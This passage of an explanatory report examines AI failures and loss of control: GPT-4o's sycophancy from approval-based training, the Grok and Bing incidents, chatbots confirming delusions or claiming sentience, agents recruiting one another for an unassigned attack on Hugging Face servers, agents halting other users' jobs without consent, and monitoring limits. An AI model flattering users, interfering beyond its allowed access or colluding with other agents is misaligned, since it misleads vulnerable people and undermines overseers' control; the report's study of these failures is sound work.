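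The new feed, with the algorithm switched off, did change what people saw and did. They spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a second experiment, which cut by roughly a third the content that about 23,000 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources. Their attitudes again stayed much the same. Attitudes also stayed much the same among users who stopped seeing reshared posts, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess. In *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) concluded that the results show the limits of changing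 feeds to reduce polarisation.

These large randomised experiments count against the idea that a ranking rule can readily change people's politics, but they are weaker evidence about Myanmar. Americans in 2020 had many sources of news and mostly settled opinions, whereas the UN mission found that for most users in Myanmar "Facebook is the Internet". The experiments also changed the feed for individuals while everyone around them kept the old one, so they could not detect an effect that works through a whole society. Publishers had the same reasons to write inflammatory posts, and participants still met friends who had read them. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its usual ranking during the study period to limit misinformation, so the comparison group was not seeing the ordinary feed.

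Two later experiments on X found that changing how feeds were ranked affected users' political attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser tool to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. Seeing fewer such posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them cooler by a similar amount. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched to the chronological feed did not shift back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching.

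That asymmetry is one possible explanation for the 2020 results. Guess and colleagues measured what happened when people who had used an algorithmic feed for years stopped using it, which may reveal little about how the feed first affected them. The asymmetry also means that a ranking rule's effects can persist after a company removes the rule.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

A chatbot can learn from approval much as a recommendation feed does. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it began to praise users' ideas and agree with them to an absurd degree, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

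OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in weights can have a large effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and quality has the rest, the total scores are

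honest = 0.8 − 0.3w,

flattering = 0.6 + 0.3w.

When w is 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one scores 0.69. Raising w to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68. Over many rounds of training, this small advantage can make flattery a habit.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to expose the sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that had caused the problem in training. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the evaluation and trial results were favourable.

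OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so very many of them could have used the faulty version in those few days.

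### Tay, Bing and Grok

Earlier chatbots had gone wrong more visibly. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users coordinated to make it post racist messages. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had not expected people to talk to a search tool for hours. It found that long conversations could confuse the model, and ten days after the launch it limited conversations to five exchanges each.

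In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began praising Hitler in public replies. By xAI's account, engineers had changed the instructions that the program adds to each request, without retraining the model. The new lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. When someone posted extremist views, Grok followed the instruction about tone and echoed them. The new instructions were live for about 16 hours. xAI found the lines responsible by removing instructions and checking how the replies changed.

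An instruction to match a user's tone sounds harmless, and a developer could easily overlook its effect when a chatbot replies to a hateful post. The instruction about offending people is harder to excuse because it encouraged some of what followed. Since an instruction takes effect as soon as someone saves it, a company can make or correct such a mistake far faster than it can retrain a model.

### Delusion, dependence and self-harm

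In 2025, doctors and families began to describe people who had become delusional, dependent or suicidal during long conversations with chatbots. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, filed a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had already acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

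OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users (560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent (1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent, possibly including some of the same people, seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Roughly one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any service with this many users will have many users in crisis.

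Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose notes described potentially harmful chatbot use, most often involving delusions. Doctors seldom ask about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher. But people with psychosis have long built delusions around radio, television and other technology, and some of these patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

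Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from chatbot conversations involving 19 people who reported psychological harm. The users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. The researchers selected people who had reported harm, so these figures do not show how common such conversations are.

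The best source on how often chatbots could seriously distort users' beliefs is a 2026 study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues from Anthropic and the University of Toronto. They used AI software to look for such conversations, for example ones in which Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory, and it flagged about one in 1,300. The software estimated the potential for harm and could not check what happened to users afterwards. Users tended to rate the troubling conversations more favourably than others, which is a problem for any company that trains its models on user ratings.

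Randomised experiments come closest to showing how chatbots affect people. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or voice and on different kinds of topic. People who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. The study also had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the chatbot made people lonelier overall.

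Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom received flattering advice about a personal conflict. The flattered group became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers more highly. The experiments show that flattery caused these changes, but the effect was mild and the researchers measured it only immediately afterwards.

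Chatbots can also help. In a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use it or to wait. Among users with symptoms of depression, those symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent, considerably more than in the waiting group. Clinicians designed Therabot and staff monitored its conversations, so the result does not apply to general chatbots, but it does show that talking to a machine about one's troubles is not harmful in itself.

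Together, the studies show that flattery changes people's judgement and that chatbots have confirmed some vulnerable people's delusions. Researchers do not know whether chatbots have raised the overall rate of psychosis or suicide, and no ethics committee would let them test this by assigning vulnerable people to a flattering chatbot for months. The companies could get closer to an answer by comparing signs of crisis among users before and after an abrupt change such as the April update, which altered the model for everyone at once, regardless of their state of mind.

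### Whether these systems escaped control

None of these systems resisted the companies that made them. The companies could change or withdraw each one, and how quickly they did so depended mainly on how soon they noticed the problem and how much they wanted to act.

| System | What revealed the problem | Time before the company acted |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Its public posts | Less than a day |
| Bing | Conversations that users published | Ten days after launch |
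| Grok | Its public replies | About 16 hours |
| GPT-4o | Use after release | About two days after full release |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Activists' warnings from 2012 | More than five years before it banned leading instigators |

The public failures were the easiest to correct, because anyone could see a chatbot praising Hitler. Failures in feeds and flattering conversations are harder to notice, because each user sees a different feed and the conversations are private and pleasant. According to Warofka's figures, Facebook itself detected only 13 per cent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, and relied on other people to report the rest. By the third quarter of 2018, it detected 63 per cent. Hateful posts have continued to appear, and Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) assessed 232 found on Facebook over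 a year of monitoring.

Facebook could have stopped ranking by engagement, but it could not reliably constrain what the ranking promoted. An internal document from about 2019 estimated that the company acted on roughly 2 per cent of hate speech on the platform, and its writer knew of no way to demote such content without demoting much else. The events in Myanmar therefore meet part of the UN panel's definition of loss of control. But "escape" is the wrong word, because activists had told the company what was happening and it kept running a system that made money. GPT-4o's flattery was a brief failure to direct a model. It looks like a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, unless later evidence ties it to serious harm.

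Users can also make a system harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a friend. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within about a day and did not remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Users defended the model out of attachment, without any action by the model to protect itself, and training on their approval had helped make it a model they would like.

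## How one failure spreads to other systems

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one triggers others, and it can do far more damage than the original fault. If a company discovers a fault in its chatbot, withdrawing the chatbot does not help much once the fault has spread to systems that other people run. Researchers studied cascades in nuclear plants, power grids and markets long before AI agents existed.

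### Why some accidents are "normal"

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow began with the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. He argued that engineers' usual response to an accident, adding warnings and safeguards, often fails because each addition makes the system more complicated and may create a new kind of accident.

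In Perrow's terms, a system is complex if separate faults can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if its parts affect each other so directly and quickly that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. Perrow called such accidents "normal", meaning inevitable rather than frequent.

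*Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for students at Ohio University, describes four faults in the Three Mile Island accident. About a cup of water leaked from a seal and probably caused a false signal that stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed.

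All this happened within 13 seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the coolant. Meanwhile the operators followed standard procedure and cut back the flow of emergency water, because their instruments indicated that part of the system was about to overfill. This made things worse, although it would have been appropriate if the system really had been about to overfill.

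In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserved the term "normal accident" for cases where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the faults combine anyway. He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blamed on management. By that test, the attack on Hugging Face was not a normal accident either, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and let the tests continue.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are complex and tightly coupled but have very few catastrophes, which they credited to training and constant attention to small errors. The dispute is hard to settle because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed. Whichever side is right, Perrow's practical advice still applies. He recommended building systems from modules so that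 a failure in one module stays there.

### A simple model of a cascade

Suppose that each failure directly causes R others on average. One initial failure leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. While R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

If each failed system causes an average of R others to fail, one initial failure leads to an average total of 2 failures when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9, counting the first. When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and failures can keep spreading until something stops them or no working systems are left. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) uses the same threshold for power failures.

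Outcomes vary widely around the average. The table is based on the assumption that each failure causes a random number of further failures, with an average of R (a Poisson distribution).

| R | Expected total | Cascades that end with the first failure | Cascades that reach 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Fewer than one in a billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% |
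| 1.1 | No limit | 33% | 19% |

Even when R is 1.1, about four cascades in five die out before they reach 100 failures. An operator could therefore see a long series of small cascades in a network where a very large one is possible.

To see what raises R, it helps to split it into three parts:

R = k × p × (1 − c).

Here k is the number of other systems that rely on the one that failed, p is the chance that the failure would bring down each one if nobody intervened, and c is the chance that a person or a safeguard catches it first. If k is 10, p is 0.2 and c is 0.6, then R is 0.8 and the expected total is 5.

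More connections raise k, and an increase from 10 to 13 alone raises R to 1.04. Speed lowers c because people have less time to notice an error. If c alone falls from 0.6 to 0.45, R is 1.1. Identical components raise p because a system with the same flaw as its neighbour is likely to fail on the same input. If p alone rises to 0.3, R is 1.2.

Identical components are also dangerous because a shared flaw can make many of them fail at once, without any failure spreading from one to another. If 50 systems fail together and R is 0.8, the expected total is 50 × 5 = 250 failures.

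### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, to about 9 per cent below its opening level, and regained most of the loss within the hour. The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

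Traders were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target a selling rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

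High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading increased the volume, which raised the selling program's target, so the program sold faster as prices fell.

The cascade model shows why such a rule can be safe on one day and dangerous on another. Suppose, for illustration, that each contract the program sells leads to ten trades in the next minute. The program then sells 9 per cent of that number, or 0.9 contracts, so R is 0.9. With 12 trades per contract, R would be 1.08, and the selling would keep growing until the program ran out of contracts. The programmer who chose 9 per cent could not control how often other people's programs would trade.

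The fall soon spread from futures to shares. Programs that trade on price differences between markets sold shares as the futures fell. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "within minutes there was widespread disruption". Many firms had also set their programs to pause after a large price movement. The pauses protected each firm but together removed buyers from the market when they were most needed.

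At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, but individual shares kept falling. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in several shares, but orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers and did not coordinate their rules with New York's. More than two minutes after the halt, shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent. Prices recovered as firms restarted their programs, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

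People still disagree about what triggered the crash, though how it spread is better established. Chilton wrote that there was no single culprit. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. These details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

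Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out. An old function in it, called Power Peg, had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 engineers moved the counter elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In 2012 they wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the technician's work.

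When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. It lost roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight missed a chance to prevent this when its systems sent staff 97 emails, starting at about 8 a.m., that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff could see a huge position building up, but their monitoring tool could not block orders. Engineers then reasonably assumed that the newest change was to blame and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

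The losses stopped growing when Knight stopped sending orders. Its trades had moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent, and other traders gained or lost as a result. The fault spread quickly inside Knight but hardly at all beyond it, and no chain of other brokers failed. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

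Neither case involved modern AI. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites the 2010 crash as a precedent for interaction problems between AI systems, but the programs that regulators described followed trading rules, and the explanation doesn't depend on their being able to plan or understand language. The cases are useful for showing that a cascade can happen without any of the abilities that people fear in AI, but they are a poor guide to how often AI agents will cause one.

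### What AI agents add

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they have compatible aims but get in each other's way. They conflict when their aims clash, and they collude when they cooperate in ways people do not want. Any of these can occur even if each agent would behave acceptably alone.

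The most obvious reason failures spread is that many agents share a model, so an agent that checks another's work may have the same blind spot. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors, three independent reviewers would all miss the same error 0.1 per cent of the time, while three identical ones could all miss it 10 per cent of the time.

Using models from different companies gives limited protection, because the models often make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. An unexpected outcome therefore pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, and two people who always answered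 "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) is better evidence, because it subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. It still found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Agents also pass messages in ordinary language, which can carry a false belief or a goal as easily as a fact. On the message board that OpenAI's agents built, agents recruited one another for an attack that nobody had assigned. A conventional program rejects input in the wrong format, but checking the format of a message doesn't reveal whether it is true.

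*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions in each of six systems for running teams of agents. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a designated reviewer. Agents have good reason to trust their instructions, so an accidental mistake in the middle of a task might spread less. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

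Competition for resources is the third feature. Agents with the same model and the same information tend to make the same choice, which is a problem if there isn't enough for everyone. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents each had to choose between two services, A and B, after learning that A had completed a job. They could have completed eight jobs by splitting up. If each had chosen A at random with probability 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 on average. When all nine chose A, they completed fewer jobs than that and left B idle.

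### An error that is nobody's job to fix

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents is as careful as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching enough of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers measured which goal the agents gave up.

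In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmers, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a developer could not have predicted the result on one task from the result on the other.

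Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would miss sick patients, and try to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, which shrank to 4 when the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. In the cascade model, c fell because each agent checked only its own part.

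The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. Another AI model labelled the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. The link was also weaker on the news task. All five models were Anthropic's. A team that missed more sepsis cases also spent less money, so it had made a different and more dangerous trade-off between spending and missed cases.

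### Agents that share a budget or a calendar

The members of those teams shared a task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each user a separate agent and made the users depend on the same limited resource. They compared this arrangement with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, in 77 scenarios across four settings.

In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

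| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did so. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an evaluator who looked only at the total score would have preferred the agents that interfered.

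Letting agents message each other did not always help. In a simulated clinic that had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, Opus 5 agents succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time when they could message each other and 81 per cent when they couldn't. Both groups could already read shared patient notes. In a third setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. In at least 94 per cent of cases, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it ordered.

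The fixes were often simple, but each suited only one setting. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages made 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed group orders succeed, compared with 45.5 per cent when they were just run again. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. In the fourth setting, where agents competed to add code to a shared project before a deadline, telling them the order of priority largely closed the gap.

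Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create competition, and few of the failures were cascades in the strict sense. A coordinator also has information about what everyone wants, which strangers' agents will seldom have. The results matter for R because they show that agents can fail to act on a warning they have already received.

### Why most failures die out

Every part of R can also fall. Circuit breakers, which halt activity when it passes a limit, give people time to raise c. The best example is the five-second pause in 2010, but it failed to protect individual shares, which shows that pausing one market can push problems into others. US regulators later introduced coordinated pauses for individual shares. When a tariff announcement caused violent price movements on 9 April 2025, automatic halts paused futures trading on the Chicago exchange several times, according to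 the data company Databento, but nobody knows what would have happened without them.

Redundancy and diversity lower p, the chance that a failure spreads to a connected system. A hospital with a backup generator can keep running when the grid fails, and a backup of a different design is unlikely to have the same fault. Perrow's modules lower k, the number of systems a failure can reach directly. Power grids use all of these, and *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) treats R, the average number of further outages each outage causes, as below 1 in blackouts. This means the outages eventually die out, though they can become very large first.

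Agents do not always amplify what they receive. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Hostile posts early in a discussion made later replies more hostile, but the agents rarely escalated a quarrel and tended to drop out of it. In a laboratory test, *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) traced a single error through networks of agents. Increasing each agent's connections from two to four spread the error further, but adding more had little effect on the total spread.

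But R may not stay low. Some researchers conjecture that power grids drift towards the threshold, although the mechanism is unclear. Companies that run agents have a commercial reason to let R rise towards it too, because a check that rarely catches anything looks like a waste of money.

### How to tell whether agent networks are near the threshold

Nobody has measured R for the agents now in use. If investigators could trace which failure caused which, the estimate would be easy. As long as R is below 1,

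R = 1 − (initial failures ÷ all failures).

If 100 failures began with 80 separate faults, R is about 0.2, and if they began with 10, it is about 0.9. Blackout researchers can estimate R this way from far less data than they would need to observe the largest blackouts directly.

Counts of AI incidents do not link failures in this way. People seldom report a failure that stays small, which makes R look too high. But if an agent at one company corrupts data that an agent at another company uses, two reports may describe a single cascade, which makes R look too low. To link such reports, companies would need to record where their agents' inputs came from and share those records after an incident.

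Cascade sizes are a second kind of evidence. When R is 0.5, a cascade of 100 failures should practically never happen, so even a few would be a warning. The absence of such large cascades is reassuring only if many smaller failures have been observed.

Researchers could fill gaps in the records by planting a harmless false statement in a copy of a working network, counting how many agents pass it on, and repeating the test with more connections or less human review. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses a method that takes fewer resources. It measures how single agents respond to errors and combines the results to predict which networks will spread errors most. This method can rank designs but can't locate the threshold.

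Such tests would have to include agents from several developers, and SIPRI noted in 2025 that no framework required or enabled this. They would also have to cover conditions of unusual stress. Before the US stock market's flash crash on 6 May 2010, a regulator who measured how selling spread on ordinary days would have found little to worry about, because there were usually enough buyers to absorb it.

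## Detecting, stopping and undoing a failure

When an automated system starts doing damage, people have to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide to intervene, stop the system and repair what they can. A delay at any step allows more damage, and an early alarm doesn't help if the person who hears it has no authority to act.

If a system does damage at a steady rate, then

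harm = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop).

The time people take to decide what to do includes the time they need to understand the problem. Repair comes later and affects how much of the harm lasts.

### An accounting agent that cost $50,000

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's cybersecurity business, Mandiant, describes a case that shows how quickly costs can build up, even without an attacker (summarised in Churchill, 2026, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*). A global financial-services company used an agent to sort out anomalies in its accounts, and let it read and change the billing databases. When the agent came to a corrupted record with an empty value, its formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and in under an hour it sent more than 15,000 paid requests to other software. It ran up a bill of about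 $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

If the agent ran for a full hour, it spent about $830 a minute. The first row of the table gives an invented breakdown of that hour, and the other rows show what would have reduced the bill.

| Situation | Notice | Decide | Stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff eventually see the problem | 50 min | 8 min | 2 min | $50,000 |
| Staff decide and stop twice as fast | 50 min | 4 min | 1 min | $46,000 |
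| An alarm sounds after five minutes | 5 min | 8 min | 2 min | $12,500 |
| Software halts the agent after 100 requests | – | – | 24 seconds in total | $330 |

Given these times, training the staff to react faster would have saved little, because they were unaware of the problem for most of the hour. An automatic limit would have acted without waiting for anyone to notice the problem or decide what to do, and so would have saved almost everything.

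The formula understates the harm from delay when a failure spreads. If the rate of damage doubled every ten minutes, waiting ten minutes longer to stop the failure would more than double the total damage. The formula is also of little use for damage that happens all at once. An agent that deletes a database does all the harm in the first second, so a company has to prevent the deletion or be able to reverse it.

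### Why warnings come late or go unread

The accounting agent sent about four requests a second, too fast for a person to check each one. A company can watch totals instead, but some totals arrive late. InfoQ (2026) points out that cloud computing logs record a request within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. At the accounting agent's rate, a company that watched only its spending could lose $1.2 million before it noticed the problem.

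Many companies don't know what to monitor. Mandiant wrote in the March 2026 edition of its report that security teams "simply did not know where to start" with AI. Some departments had deployed AI tools without telling the IT staff, and AI projects generally had no list of the hardware, software and networks they relied on. Mandiant advises companies to set alerts for sudden jumps in the amount of text a model processes, and for unusual sequences of actions, such as reading a database and immediately contacting an outside service. An alert for jumps in text volume would probably have caught the accounting agent.

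Detection is also difficult for AI developers. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were probably the ones running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do.

More alerts are not always better. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would raise 95 correct alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99 per cent of the time. If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers.

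Hospitals have had problems with ignored alerts for decades. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Some of the overrides were correct because the alerts were useless, but each useless alert gives a doctor a reason to ignore the next one.

A company can reduce alerts by requiring checks on fewer actions. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had let its coding agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask permission only for actions that reached outside it. In the company's own use, permission requests fell by 84 per cent. This leaves people more attention for each remaining request, but the figure does not show whether they catch more mistakes.

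### Working out what the system is doing

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that safety engineers already use for other hazardous systems. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller receives information through sensors, forms a picture of what is happening, and acts on the process to keep it within set limits. Control is lost when the process leaves those limits, even if every part works as designed.

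The accounting agent fits this description. The staff were the controller, the logs and bills were their sensors, and they could act by cutting off the agent's access. A sensible limit might have been to require approval for any single correction costing more than $100. According to Churchill, nobody had told the agent what would count as going too far. An engineer who looked only for a broken part would have found the corrupted record and the failed tool, and might have repaired both without adding a limit.

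The method also draws attention to the controller's picture of events, which can be wrong even when the sensors work, as happened with the valve light at Three Mile Island. Barrett and colleagues have worked out the method for a simple system with one controller but have not fully extended it to groups of agents or to systems that change their own training, so it does not yet cover many of the failures in the previous section.

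AI makes it harder for the people in charge to understand what is happening. An operator can read an agent's chain of thought, but it may run to millions of words and may not give the real cause of what the agent did. Developers therefore use other AI models to monitor their agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that people may then struggle to understand and verify the monitoring itself. The report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the leading AI companies.

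Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, which doesn't rely on what the model writes. Anthropic has tools that translate this activity into text, and it has built monitors on them that run on its models in production. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer can use them to find problems that other checks miss, but can't treat finding nothing as evidence that a model is safe.

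### Automation bias and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the human side of the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not automate. The operator has to watch for faults and take over when the machine fails. Experiments had shown that even motivated observers lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a process in which almost nothing happens. The skills for taking over also fade without practice, even though the unusual conditions that require a takeover call for more skill than normal operation.

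Bainbridge also noticed that an automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator learns of it only when the system can no longer compensate. She concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

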